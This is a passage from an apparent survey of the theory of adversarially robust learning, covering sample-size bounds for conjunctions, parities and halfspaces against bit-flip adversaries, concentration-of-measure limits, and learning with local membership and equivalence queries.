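1. Consider the inputs that leave the target at its test i and the hypothesis at its test j. A k-CNF formula describes this set, meaning a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause joins at most k bits or negated bits with "or". If the two labels differ, the whole set consists of errors, so a low ordinary error makes it small.
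2. From the formula, pick as many clauses as possible such that no two of them share a bit.
3. If there are many of these clauses, a typical input violates a large number of them. One flip can repair at most one of these clauses, because they have no bits in common. The adversary therefore rarely has enough flips to move the input into the set.
4. If there are only a few, consider every way of fixing the bits that they contain. Each remaining clause includes at least one fixed bit, so it is either settled or shorter by at least one. This leaves formulas with clauses of at most k − 1 bits, to which the previous step of the induction applies.

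For a fixed k, steps 1 and 4 produce only polynomially many cases. So if the ordinary error is below a certain polynomial in ε and 1/n, the risk against log n flips is below ε.

The number of examples is polynomial, but the powers are very large. Gourdeau and colleagues give the power of 1/ε as of order 8^k·(1 + α)^(2k²), and the power of n as k times that. For k = 1 and α = 1, both expressions equal 32, up to an unspecified constant factor. With ε = 0.1, (1/ε)³² is already 10³². For k of 2 or more, the powers must be somewhat larger than stated, because the proof undercounts the cases in step 4, where there are 2^(kM) ways to fix the bits of M clauses with k bits each. Correcting this multiplies the power by a factor that depends only on k, so the number of examples remains polynomial.

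This upper bound is far above the lower bound, which comes from plain conjunctions under the uniform distribution and doesn't depend on k, α or ε. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a learner designed for robustness might need fewer examples than their method, which runs an ordinary learner unchanged with a very small error target. Their result therefore proves that the threshold is log n but offers little guidance on how much data to collect.

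### Classes that are easier or harder than they look

Parities are easy to learn robustly, even though flipping a single bit that a parity counts changes its value. In the 2021 version, Gourdeau and colleagues observe that two different parities disagree whenever an odd number of ones falls on the positions that only one of them counts. On a log-Lipschitz distribution, the two disagree with probability at least 1/(1 + α). An ordinary proper learner with an error below 1/(1 + α) must therefore have found the target, so its risk is 0 even if the adversary can flip all n bits.

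Under the uniform distribution, any wrong parity disagrees with the target on half of all strings. For n = 100, there are 2^100 parities, and the probability that any wrong one fits 107 examples is at most 2^100/2^107, which is less than 1%. So 107 examples are enough for robustness against an adversary with any budget, while a conjunction with a budget of 10 takes hundreds of thousands. The difference comes from how often hypotheses disagree, not from the sensitivity of the target. A small sample rules out the wrong parities because they disagree with the target so often. Two long conjunctions differ on so few strings that a sample rarely includes one, but the adversary can reach those strings from most inputs.

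Majority functions, which output the more common value among a fixed odd-sized set of bits, are also exactly learnable under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau proves this by comparing each bit with the label. For n = 100, a bit in the set agrees with the label on at least about 54% of inputs, while any other bit agrees on exactly 50%. On the order of n·log(n/δ) examples are enough to identify which of the n bits belong to the set, so the threshold is n.

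A decision tree is like a decision list with branches. Each internal node tests one bit, and the leaf an input reaches gives its label. The 2021 version shows that for two trees with s nodes in total, on a log-Lipschitz distribution with ρ = log n, the risk is below ε whenever the ordinary error is below some fixed polynomial in 1/s, 1/n and ε. As with lists, a low ordinary error means the trees must agree at all shallow leaves, and the adversary can rarely move an input to any particular deep leaf.

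This bound compares two trees but does not give an algorithm for learning one. If trees are limited to polynomially many nodes, the logarithm of the number of possible trees is polynomial, so choosing any of them that fits the sample would take only polynomially many examples. The obstacle is running time, because researchers do not know whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn decision trees, even without an adversary.

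### Can every efficient learner withstand log n flips?

All the classes above are efficiently learnable under the uniform distribution against log n flips. In 2021, Gourdeau and colleagues asked whether the same is true of every efficiently PAC-learnable class. In 2023, Gourdeau listed a version of this question as open, asking whether every efficient PAC learner is also an efficient robust learner in this setting.

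The answer to the question as worded is no. The counterexample below does not come from those papers, but it needs only one classical fact from coding theory. For every r, there is a set of binary strings of length 2^r − 1, called a Hamming code, that contains one in every 2^r strings of that length. Every other string of that length is one bit flip away from a string in the set. The smallest useful case is the pair 000 and 111, since every other three-bit string is one flip away from one of them.

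Suppose n = 1,024, so log n = 10. The first 630 bits form ten blocks of 63, and the rest are ignored. Let A be the set of strings in which every block belongs to the Hamming code of length 63. The class has two functions, one that always outputs 0 and one that outputs 1 exactly on A.

- Ordinary learning is easy, as it is for any class of two functions.
- The adversary can move any input into A by flipping at most one bit in each block, which takes at most ten flips. The two functions disagree there, so their risk against each other is 1, and every hypothesis has a risk of at least 1/2 against one of them.
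- A random string belongs to A with probability 1/64^10, or about 10⁻¹⁸. A sample of a billion examples contains such a string with probability below one in a billion, and without one the two functions give every example the same label.

For general n, with log n blocks of roughly n/log n bits each, the probability of A falls faster than the inverse of any polynomial in n. No efficient robust learner exists for this class, even though its VC dimension is 1. With fewer and longer blocks, the same construction works for any budget that grows without limit, however slowly.

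The counterexample also shows that the positive results depend on the shape of the set of strings on which two functions disagree. For conjunctions, lists and trees, this set is clustered, so if it is rare enough, it remains small after the adversary extends it by log n flips in every direction. The set A is just as rare, but its members are spread so evenly that the adversary can reach one from anywhere. A general theorem would therefore need an assumption about the shape of these sets, which a bound on the VC dimension does not provide.

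### Halfspaces

The question remains interesting for natural classes, especially halfspaces, which Gourdeau singles out because they are the building blocks of neural networks. Their threshold can't exceed log n, since every monotone conjunction is a halfspace. Majority functions, which are halfspaces with equal weights, have the much higher threshold of n. Gourdeau's 2023 table of thresholds lists halfspaces on log-Lipschitz distributions as log n, with a question mark.

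A common way to learn under the uniform distribution is to approximate the target by a sum of simple terms, such as parities of a few bits. Gourdeau explains that the usual analysis of this method doesn't extend to exact risk. It bounds the average squared difference between the approximation and the target over all strings, but exact risk depends on the largest difference in the ball around each input. Even when the average is small, most balls can contain a string on which the difference is large.

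In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) made progress on a related problem with real-valued inputs, drawn from a family of distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. Under these distributions, only a proportion of order r of the inputs lies within distance r of a halfspace's boundary, so halfspaces are stable. But the fastest known general method outputs a more complicated function, the sign of a polynomial, whose label may change close to a large share of the inputs.

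Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm adds a correction that estimates how often a random perturbation would change each input's label and switches the label if this happens too often. The corrected function's ordinary error is within order ε of the best halfspace's, and only a fraction of order r + ε of the inputs have a label change within distance r. The algorithm needs about n^(1/ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is polynomial in n for a fixed ε but not in 1/ε. Lange and Vasilyan also measure whether the hypothesis keeps its own label near each input, which gives a bound on constant risk. Their theorem therefore leaves open whether halfspaces on bit strings can reach a threshold of log n under exact risk.

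## Can unlimited training data remove adversarial examples?

The lower bounds so far limit what a learner can find out from its examples. Another family of no-free-lunch theorems applies to any classifier that makes some errors, whatever data and method produced it. For many high-dimensional distributions, nearly every input lies close to one of the errors, so an adversary can almost always reach one with a modest perturbation. More data can make the errors rarer, but they have to become extremely rare before the adversary has trouble finding one nearby.

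### Why almost every input is close to an error

The error region of a hypothesis h is the set of inputs where h disagrees with the target, and its probability is the ordinary error. The adversary succeeds whenever the test input is within distance ρ of this region, so the exact risk is the probability of the region expanded by ρ in every direction.

A uniformly random string of n = 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Suppose h is wrong exactly on the strings with at most 4,883 ones, which make up about 1% of the total. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, and the adversary can turn any of these into an error by flipping at most 117 ones to zeros. With up to 233 flips, it can do the same to 99% of all strings.

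Other error regions of the same probability are at least as easy to reach. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set whose probability is not tiny. A short proof for bit strings uses McDiarmid's inequality. Let f(x) be the number of flips between x and the nearest error. Flipping one bit changes f by at most 1. For any such function of n independent bits, the probability that its value is at least b below the mean is at most e^(−2b²/n), and the same bound holds for values at least b above the mean.

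1. Let a be the mean of f. On the error region f is 0, which is a below the mean, so 0.01 ≤ e^(−2a²/n). This gives a ≤ √(n·ln(100)/2), or about 152.
2. The probability that f exceeds its mean by 59 or more is at most e^(−2·59²/n), which is just under 1/2.
3. At least half of all strings are therefore within about 152 + 59 = 211 flips of an error.

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos and colleagues improved the constants with an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets grow least when they expand. On bit strings these sets are the Hamming balls, and the strings with at most 4,883 ones form one centered on the all-zeros string. At this error rate, an adversary therefore never needs more than the 117 flips in the example to reach half of all inputs. For any n, an adversary can raise an error of 1% to 50% with at most 1.52√n flips, and for large n about 1.17√n are enough.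 When n is a million, about 1,170 flips, or 0.1% of the bits, are enough.

Making the classifier more accurate increases these numbers only slowly. For n = 10,000, the isoperimetric inequality gives approximately:

| Ordinary error | Flips that reach half of all inputs | Flips that reach 99% of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 117 | 233 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 186 | 302 |
| 1 in a million | 238 | 354 |
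| 1 in a billion | 300 | 416 |

If ordinary error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, ten million times as much data makes the adversary's task about two and a half times as hard.

### Beyond uniform bit strings

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version for any space with a distance and a probability distribution. They use the concentration function α(b), which is the largest probability that can remain outside a set of probability at least 1/2 after expanding the set by b.

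Their theorem is that if the ordinary error exceeds α(b), an adversary with budget b can reach an error from more than half of all inputs. Suppose it could not. The inputs from which it cannot reach an error would then have probability at least 1/2, and expanding this set by b would cover all but α(b) of the probability. The error region has probability greater than α(b), so it would overlap the expanded set, and some input in the original set would be within b of an error, which is a contradiction. Once the adversary can reach an error from half of the inputs, a further budget b₂ lets it do so from all but α(b₂) of them.

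The theorem is useful when α falls quickly. In a normal Lévy family, α(b) is at most a constant times e^(−k·b²/n) for some constant k, if distances are scaled so that a typical input has length about n. Such families include the uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, Gaussian distributions, and every distribution with n independent coordinates under Hamming distance. The coordinates need not be bits or have the same distribution.

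These theorems show that a nearby error exists, but an adversary also has to find it. For distributions with n independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proved that an adversary can find one in polynomial time if the ordinary error is at least the inverse of some polynomial in n.

### Dohmatob's theorem

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved what he called a "strong" no-free-lunch theorem for constant risk. It treats each class of inputs separately. Let μ be the distribution of the inputs whose true label is k. The theorem assumes that μ satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which requires, for every other distribution ν,

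W(ν, μ) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖μ)).

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how easily ν can be distinguished from μ using data. σ acts as a noise level. A Gaussian distribution satisfies the inequality if its standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. The uniform distribution on a sphere of radius r in p dimensions satisfies it with σ = r/√(p − 1). The assumption also holds after a smooth transformation, with a different σ. If a generator turns Gaussian noise into images and stretches distances by at most a factor L, the images satisfy the inequality with σ multiplied by L.

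Let e_k be the classifier's ordinary error on class k, and define a critical budget

ρ₀ = σ·√(2·ln(1/e_k)).

For any budget ρ of at least ρ₀, the robust accuracy on class k is at most

exp(−(ρ − ρ₀)²/(2σ²)).

The proof again compares the errors with the inputs out of the adversary's reach. Let B be the set of inputs to which the classifier gives a label other than k, and let C be the set of inputs farther than ρ from B. Restricting μ to B gives a distribution with relative entropy ln(1/μ(B)), and likewise for C. Turning one restricted distribution into the other means moving all the probability by at least ρ. The transportation-cost inequality, applied to both, therefore gives

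ρ ≤ σ·√(2·ln(1/μ(B))) + σ·√(2·ln(1/μ(C))).

The first term is ρ₀, and solving for μ(C) gives the theorem.

With an error of 1%, ρ₀ is 3.03σ. The bound on robust accuracy falls to 50% at 4.21σ and to 1% at 6.07σ. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical Gaussian input is about 100σ from the centre of its class, so 4.21σ is a relatively small change. The 4.21σ figure also matches the McDiarmid calculation, whose exponent has the same form with σ = √n/2. For n = 10,000, σ is 50 flips, so 4.21σ is about 211 flips.

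The theorem applies only if the classifier makes some errors on class k. If the classes overlap, no amount of data removes these errors. Suppose two equally likely Gaussian classes have standard deviation σ and centres 4.66σ apart. The best possible classifier misclassifies 1% of unaltered inputs, and an adversary that can move inputs by 2.33σ raises this error rate to 50%.

More data can even make a classifier worse for a time. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning under Evasion and Hybrid Attacks* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody) cites a 2020 result by Chen and colleagues about halfspaces trained to minimise constant risk on a mixture of Gaussians. For some budgets, the error first falls and then rises as the sample grows.

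### A faulty corollary and two experiments

Dohmatob also states a corollary for adversaries that may change every one of p coordinates by a small amount. It divides the critical budget by √p, so in 10,000 dimensions with σ = 1, changing each coordinate by 0.061 should reduce an accuracy of 99% to at most 1%. The corollary does not hold in general, because it treats the adversary as if it could use its whole budget on one coordinate. Suppose a class has a standard Gaussian distribution and the classifier errs when the first coordinate is below −2.33. Only that coordinate affects the prediction, so changing every coordinate by 0.061 still leaves the accuracy at about 98.8%. The corollary does hold for linear classifiers that give all coordinates equal weight, and the main theorem is unaffected.

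The experiments use this kind of adversary. In the first experiment, every feature is equally informative, so a good classifier should weight them about equally and the corollary should roughly hold. Dohmatob trained a neural network with hidden layers of 200 and 100 units on simulated data (the text gives 1,000 features, the figure caption 10,000). As the adversary's budget grew, robust accuracy fell slowly up to the predicted critical value and exponentially beyond it. At twice that value, robust accuracy was below the ordinary error rate.

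The second experiment used a convolutional network with 98% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Robust accuracy again fell slowly, then sharply, to chance level. Dohmatob takes this as a sign that the theorem may apply more widely than he could prove, but says firmer evidence would require more experiments. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that MNIST might not satisfy the transportation-cost inequality. The sharp fall is also weak evidence for concentration, because it would occur under any distribution if most inputs were about equally far from the classifier's decision boundary.

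### From concentration to numbers of examples

In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos and colleagues turned concentration into a lower bound on the number of examples for exact risk:

1. Given a sample size m, choose two possible targets that disagree on a set Δ with probability of order 1/m but at most 1/(100m). Monotone conjunctions provide such pairs under the uniform distribution. If one requires k − 1 bits and the other requires the same bits and one more, they disagree on 1/2^k of all strings.
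2. With probability at least 0.99, no training example falls in Δ, so the sample does not reveal which function is the target.
3. On each input in Δ, the hypothesis is wrong for one of the two targets. For at least one target, its ordinary error is therefore at least half the probability of Δ, which is still of order 1/m.
4. By concentration, an adversary with a budget of order √(n·ln m) can reach this error region from 99% of inputs.

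A learner that withstands a budget of ρ therefore needs at least 2^Ω(ρ²/n) examples, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. The bound holds even if the learner only has to achieve an exact risk of 0.9 with 51% confidence. If ρ is a fixed fraction of n, the number of examples needed is exponential in n. Diochnos and colleagues also state an exponential bound for budgets that grow more slowly than n, but it holds only for a learner that must withstand every such budget. For a single budget of n^(3/4), the exponent is of order √n.

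The bound is trivial when ρ is below about √n, because the exponent is at most a constant in that range. At n = 10,000 and ρ = 100, the adversary can expand an error of 2.3% to half of all inputs. The argument therefore shows only that a learner needs an ordinary error below 2.3% to keep its exact risk below 1/2, which may take no more than tens of examples. By contrast, for the same n and ρ, the 2^(κρ) bound for conjunctions shows that about 6 · 10⁵⁹ examples are too few.

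The shape of the error region explains this difference. A bound based only on concentration has to hold even for Hamming balls, the regions that are hardest to reach. Conjunctions tend to differ on sets that are much easier to reach. The strings in which 20 given bits are all 1 have a probability of about one in a million, and half of all strings are within 10 flips of one. For a Hamming ball of the same probability, half of all strings are within 238 flips. The advantage of the concentration argument is that it applies to any normal Lévy family and any class with suitable pairs of targets.

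One such class is the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, with Gaussian inputs. Diochnos and colleagues remark that if the numbers defining a halfspace can have infinite precision, robust learning is impossible with any number of examples. A direct argument shows why, even in two dimensions. Suppose each coordinate has standard deviation 1, and the learner outputs a halfspace whose boundary meets the target's at a tiny angle. The adversary can move an input straight to the target's boundary and, if necessary, slightly past it, so that it lands in the thin wedge between the two boundaries. With a budget of 3, this works for 99.7% of inputs, however small the angle is. A learner that outputs a halfspace therefore has an exact risk of at least 99.7% unless it finds the target exactly. More data can make the ordinary error arbitrarily small, but the exact risk hardly changes.

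All the mistakes in this example are on altered inputs very close to the true boundary, where a wrong label may do little harm. With finite precision, only finitely many halfspaces exist, so a large enough sample identifies the target.

Unlimited data does not help if the adversary can also delete a small fraction of the training examples. Diochnos and colleagues call this combination a hybrid attack. Suppose inputs are strings of n = 10,000 bits, and the two possible targets are a conjunction of 19 bits and the same conjunction with a twentieth bit added. The targets disagree on about one string in a million. If the adversary deletes every training example on which they disagree, the learner cannot tell them apart, however large the original sample. For one of the targets, the learner's hypothesis then has an ordinary error of at least about one in two million. Concentration of measure alone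 implies that an adversary who can flip about 245 bits can reach an error from half of all inputs.

### Classifiers without errors

In the talk *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Dohmatob (2019) acknowledged that bounds of this kind rest on very strong assumptions and fail for perfect classifiers. A perfect classifier's error region is empty, so expanding it produces nothing. A learner can sometimes reach zero error with little data, as it does for parities under the uniform distribution.

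Unlimited data can remove adversarial examples if the learner eventually finds the target exactly. If no function the learner can output agrees with the target everywhere, some errors remain however large the sample is. On a concentrated distribution, an adversary with a large enough budget can exploit these errors.

The 2019 impossibility theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues limits what a learner can find out from examples, and it covers a case that the concentration theorems miss. In its simplest version, the hypothesis has an exact risk of 1 although its error region has probability 0, so the concentration theorems give no bound. Those theorems limit how robust an imperfect classifier can be, and they apply even when a designer knows the target perfectly but has to use a classifier that cannot match it everywhere.

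For constant risk, a different bound, which Dohmatob's talk credits to Bhagoji and colleagues, also covers perfect classifiers. Suppose two classes are equally likely, and we match inputs of one class with inputs of the other when their balls overlap. The adversary can turn both inputs in a matched pair into the same altered input, which any classifier mislabels for one of the two. If q is the largest share of the probability that can be matched this way, every classifier has a constant risk of at least q/2. In the earlier example where bits 1 and 2 are always equal, all the inputs can be matched, which gives the same lower bound of 1/2 as before.

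### Distributions that are not concentrated

The theorems also fail if the probability lies in clusters that are far apart. In the earlier example, each bit copies the same hidden coin toss with a 10% chance of error. With n = 10,000, nearly every string has about 1,000 ones or about 9,000. If a classifier errs only on strings in the first cluster, an adversary must flip about 8,000 bits to turn a string from the second into an error. The exact risk therefore stays at or below about 1/2 until the adversary's budget is very large. This distribution is log-Lipschitz with α = 9, so limiting how much one flip changes the probability does not guarantee concentration.

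Within each cluster, however, the bits are independent and concentration applies. If the classifier makes some errors in both clusters, a budget of order √n is again enough to move almost every input to an error. This is why Dohmatob states his assumption for each class separately. A distribution can avoid the theorem only if it is not concentrated even within a class, for instance because the class consists of many distant clusters.

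*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives a necessary condition for a robust classifier to exist. With inputs in the unit ball and constant risk, at least one class must place nearly all of its probability on a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is because the set of robustly classified inputs in a class must still fit inside the ball after expanding by ρ. In 1,000 dimensions with ρ = 0.1, that set can occupy at most 0.9^1000 of the ball's volume, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. The restriction is weaker than it sounds, since a ball of radius 0.9 occupies the same share.

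*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that such localisation is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because two classes may each occupy a tiny volume and still lie close together. When the data are localised, the assumptions behind the concentration theorems fail, and theory alone cannot determine whether adversarial examples are avoidable.

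Other results about robustness also depend on isoperimetry, the property behind concentration. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy training data with a model whose output changes only slowly with its input takes far more parameters than fitting the data alone. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains why a proof of this kind assumes isoperimetry. Without it, the standard inequalities give the same bound for slowly and rapidly changing functions, so they cannot connect robustness to the size of the model. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses isoperimetry on a space of rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. This result covers only that kind of network, unlike the earlier theorems, which apply to every imperfect classifier.

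*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, concludes that concentration alone probably cannot explain the adversarial examples found in practice. Real data may have far more structure than a uniform distribution on a sphere. If so, a robust classifier may exist, and the difficulty may be finding it with available algorithms.

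## Can the learner succeed by asking questions near its examples?

The impossibility theorem for exact risk assumes a passive learner, which receives random examples and cannot ask for other labels. In some applications the learner could ask, since a chemist can test a slightly modified compound and a radiologist can label an altered scan. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau and colleagues gave the learner this ability. They found that one kind of question makes distribution-free robust learning possible again, but only if the question covers every input the adversary could produce.

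### Asking about any input

A membership query asks for the target's label on an input the learner chooses. Gourdeau and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a learner that identifies the target exactly also learns it robustly, because a hypothesis equal to the target has exact risk 0 for every distribution and every budget.

A learner can identify a monotone conjunction over n bits with n membership queries. For each position i, it asks for the label of the string with a 0 in position i and 1s elsewhere. The label is 0 exactly when the target requires bit i. If the target requires bits 1 and 3 of five, the queries 01111 and 11011 return 0 and the other three return 1. For 100-bit strings, 100 queries are enough for any budget, whereas 363,000 random examples from the uniform distribution are too few for a budget of 10.

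Singletons are much harder to identify. A singleton gives label 1 to exactly one string, so each query checks only one candidate, and the learner may have to query nearly all 2^n strings.

An old objection to membership queries is that the learner may ask about meaningless inputs. Baum and Lang tried membership queries on handwritten characters in 1992, and the people labeling the queries often could not make sense of them. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) mentions this objection but studies unrestricted queries to find the limits of interactive learning. For some classes, a learner that can invent its own queries needs far fewer labels than one that must choose from a given pool of inputs.

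### Two kinds of local query

Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade proposed a compromise in 2013, which limits the learner to inputs close to its training examples. Gourdeau and colleagues applied this idea to robust learning and added a second, more powerful kind of question. Both have a query radius λ:

- A **local membership query** asks for the target's label on one input z within distance λ of a training example.
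- A **local equivalence query** asks whether a hypothesis h agrees with the target on the whole ball of radius λ around a training example. If it does not, the answer includes a counterexample, which is an input z in the ball with h(z) ≠ c(z).

Since there are only two labels, a counterexample also reveals the correct label of z. When λ = ρ, the learner can use a local equivalence query to check whether h makes a robust error at the queried example. Under exact risk, it usually cannot check this from random examples alone. Theorists call whatever answers the queries an oracle.

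For singletons, an equivalence query can reveal much more than a membership query. Suppose n = 100 and λ = ρ = 3, every training example is the string of zeros with label 0, and the target gives label 1 to one other string in the ball around it. If the learner submits the function that is 0 everywhere, the only possible counterexample is the string it is looking for. With membership queries, the learner would have to check up to 166,749 strings one at a time. Gourdeau proved that if ρ grows without limit as n increases, no polynomial number of local membership queries of any radius is enough to learn singletons for every distribution.

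Ordinary learning has no such gap, because random examples can replace equivalence queries. If a hypothesis has a noticeable error, a moderately large batch of fresh examples will probably contain a counterexample. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, lists many algorithms that identify a target using equivalence and membership queries and therefore also work as PAC learners with membership queries alone. This substitution fails for exact risk, because the adversary may exploit an error on a string with probability zero.

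### Why local membership queries do not rescue conjunctions

Local membership queries are enough for some classes. A learner can identify any parity from one example and n queries of radius 1 by flipping each bit in turn and checking whether the label changes. This works for every distribution and every budget.

But for conjunctions, such queries do not raise the robustness threshold above log n, even under the uniform distribution. Here a conjunction may include negated bits, as in "bit 1 is 1 and bit 2 is 0". Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, for budgets from 2 to n/4, a learner with 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) local membership queries has an expected risk of at least 15/256, or about 6%, for some target. The proof counts the targets that the answers can rule out:

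1. Fix two disjoint sets of 2ρ positions. Each set has 4^ρ conjunctions that use all its positions, one for every choice of which bits to negate. Taking one conjunction from each set gives 16^ρ pairs.
2. Every string satisfies exactly one of the conjunctions on each set. If the string has label 0, it rules out only those two conjunctions, and so at most 2·4^ρ pairs.
3. Suppose every example and every query has label 0. Together they rule out at most a fraction 3/2^ρ of the pairs, which is 3/4 for ρ = 2 and 0.3% for ρ = 10.
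4. For each remaining pair, the learner sees only zeros whichever of the two conjunctions is the target, so it outputs the same hypothesis for both. The two have a large exact risk against each other, so by the triangle inequality the hypothesis has a large risk against at least one of them.

The query radius doesn't matter, because a string with label 0 rules out only one conjunction on each set, wherever the string is.

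The same count gives a stronger bound than the theorem states. A total of q examples and queries rules out at most a fraction 2q/4^ρ of the pairs. For ρ = 10, at least half of the pairs remain after 262,000 examples and queries. The risk between the two conjunctions in a pair is above 3/4, so the learner's expected risk is still at least 3/16. The bound also applies to decision lists and halfspaces, since both classes contain the conjunctions.

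The proof does not cover monotone conjunctions, because each set of positions has only one such conjunction. Gourdeau left open whether they can be learned with far fewer local membership queries. The answer depends on the radius λ. If λ = n, every query is allowed and n queries are enough, as above. A variation of the count, which does not come from those papers, shows that a small radius does not help much.

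Let n = 10,000 and λ = ρ = 10, and let the target require ones at 20 randomly chosen positions. Random strings have about 5,000 ones and almost never more than 5,300, so a query within 10 flips of one has at most 5,310. Such a string satisfies the target with probability at most 0.531^20, or about 1 in 315,000. After 75,000 examples and queries, the learner has therefore most likely seen only labels of 0. If we choose two such targets with no positions in common, both are consistent with those labels more than half of the time, and the rest of the argument is as before.

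### Equivalence queries must reach as far as the adversary

If λ is smaller than ρ, even an unlimited number of local equivalence queries cannot make monotone conjunctions robustly learnable for every distribution. The 2022 version of the impossibility theorem already contains the proof. It puts all the probability on the string of zeros and uses two targets, one requiring the first ρ bits to be 1 and the other requiring the first ρ + 1. The targets agree on every string within distance λ of zero, so every query can have the same answer for both. But every hypothesis has an exact risk of 1 against at least one of them.

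The learner fails even if its query radius is only one bit too short. The same argument, which uses the walk of single flips from the impossibility theorem, applies to any class on bit strings with two functions that agree on some ball of radius λ but disagree somewhere outside it. For parities, queries of radius 1 are enough for every budget, because two different parities always disagree within one flip of any string.

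A learner that is unsure of the budget should overestimate it, because if h agrees with the target on a ball, it also agrees on every smaller ball inside it. But a larger radius can make each answer less informative. Suppose all the probability is on the all-zeros string, ρ = 1, and the target function returns one of the n input bits. The learner submits the function that always returns 0. With λ = 1, the counterexample contains a single 1, which identifies the target. With λ = n, the counterexample may have ones in half of the positions, and an unhelpful oracle can force at least log n queries, which is ten when n = 1,024.

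*Robust Online Learning* (2026) studies a sequential problem in which the learner knows only that the adversary's perturbation map is on a finite list. Its method runs one predictor for each map and follows the majority. It drops predictors that make mistakes and restarts with the full list when none remain. Each wrong majority vote eliminates at least half of the remaining predictors. If the list has k maps and the predictor with the correct map makes at most L mistakes, the method therefore makes at most about (L + 1)(log k + 1) mistakes.

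### How many examples and queries are enough when λ = ρ

When λ = ρ, the learner can check a hypothesis on the whole ball around each training example, so it can carry out RERM under exact risk. The target guarantees that some hypothesis has no robust errors.

For a finite class C, the calculation from ordinary learning then applies with robust errors in place of ordinary ones. If the learner outputs a function from C, the same number of examples, m = (ln |C| + ln(1/δ))/ε, is enough for every distribution and every budget. For infinite classes, Gourdeau and colleagues replace ln |C| with the VC dimension of the robust loss. Each pair of a target and a hypothesis defines a function that marks the inputs near which the two disagree, and this is the VC dimension of the class of all such functions.

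If the budget ρ equals n, every ball contains every string, so one training example is enough. The learner must then identify the target exactly, and all the difficulty is in the queries.

The number of queries depends on how many counterexamples the learner may need, a question studied in online learning. In that setting, an adversary presents inputs one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before the adversary reveals it. The Littlestone dimension L of a class is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force if some function in the class must fit all the revealed labels. Formally, L is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree in which each internal node is an input, its two branches are the two possible labels, and for each path from the root to a leaf, some function in the class fits the labels along that path.

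L is at least the VC dimension d and at most log₂ |C|. For monotone conjunctions, both bounds equal n, so L = n. For singletons, L = 1.

Littlestone's algorithm never makes more than L mistakes. For each new input, it divides the functions that still fit the data into two groups according to the label they give that input. The groups cannot both have Littlestone dimension L, because the new input could then be the root of a tree of depth L + 1. The algorithm predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the remaining group has a dimension at least 1 lower than before.

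To use this algorithm with equivalence queries, the learner forms a hypothesis that labels every input with the algorithm's current prediction. It submits this hypothesis at each training example in turn. Each counterexample is a mistake by the algorithm, so there can be at most L counterexamples. The learner may have to recheck all m examples after each one, so it uses on the order of m·L queries in total.

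Gourdeau and colleagues state this result with the value of m given above, but their proof has a gap because Littlestone's algorithm can output functions outside C. For singletons, it starts with the function that is always 0, which is not a singleton. The gap is easy to repair for strings of n bits. At most L counterexamples determine the output, so a given target has only about 2^(nL) possible outputs, and on the order of (nL + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough.

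Gourdeau also proved a lower bound on the number of queries. Suppose all the inputs in the tree must lie within distance ρ of its root, and let L_ρ be the greatest depth such a tree can have. If all the probability is on the root and the oracle is unhelpful, every learner needs at least (L_ρ − 1)/2 queries on average for a randomly chosen target.

### An efficient algorithm for conjunctions

For conjunctions, a small change to the standard learner avoids most of the rechecking and runs in polynomial time. The learner starts with the conjunction of all n bits and all n negated bits, which is always 0. It submits its hypothesis at each training example, and whenever it receives a counterexample, it removes every condition that the counterexample violates.

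As with the standard learner, the hypothesis can err only by answering 0 where the target answers 1, so every counterexample has label 1 and removes at least one condition. Removing conditions changes answers only from 0 to 1, and only where the target also answers 1. Once the hypothesis agrees with the target on a ball, it continues to agree there, so the learner never has to check that ball again. The learner needs at most m + 2n queries.

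Suppose n = 5, ρ = 2, and the target is the conjunction of bits 1 and 3. The target is monotone, so the learner can start with the conjunction of all five bits. The learner's sample contains 00001 and 00100, both labeled 0.

- The query at 00001 produces the counterexample 10101, whose label is 1. The learner strikes out bits 2 and 4, and the new hypothesis agrees with the target on the whole ball.
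- The query at 00100 produces a counterexample such as 10100. The learner strikes out bit 5, which leaves the target.

The standard learner would have learned nothing from this sample, because it contains no positive examples. The queries find positive strings near the negative examples, and these are the strings an adversary would use.

For n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, about 11,450 examples and 11,650 equivalence queries are enough for every distribution and every budget ρ. With local membership queries, 262,000 examples and queries are too few when ρ = 10, even under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau's lower bound on the number of equivalence queries is about n/2 for ρ ≥ 2.

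### Halfspaces and adversaries of limited precision

For halfspaces on bit strings, Gourdeau and colleagues use Winnow, an online algorithm that multiplies or divides its weights after each mistake. If the target has integer weights, and the absolute values of its weights and cut-off add up to at most W, the learner needs on the order of m·W²·log n queries, where m is the number of examples. Winnow's own weights may exceed this limit, but there are at most 2^(n²) halfspaces on n bits, so on the order of (n² + log(1/δ))/ε examples are always enough.

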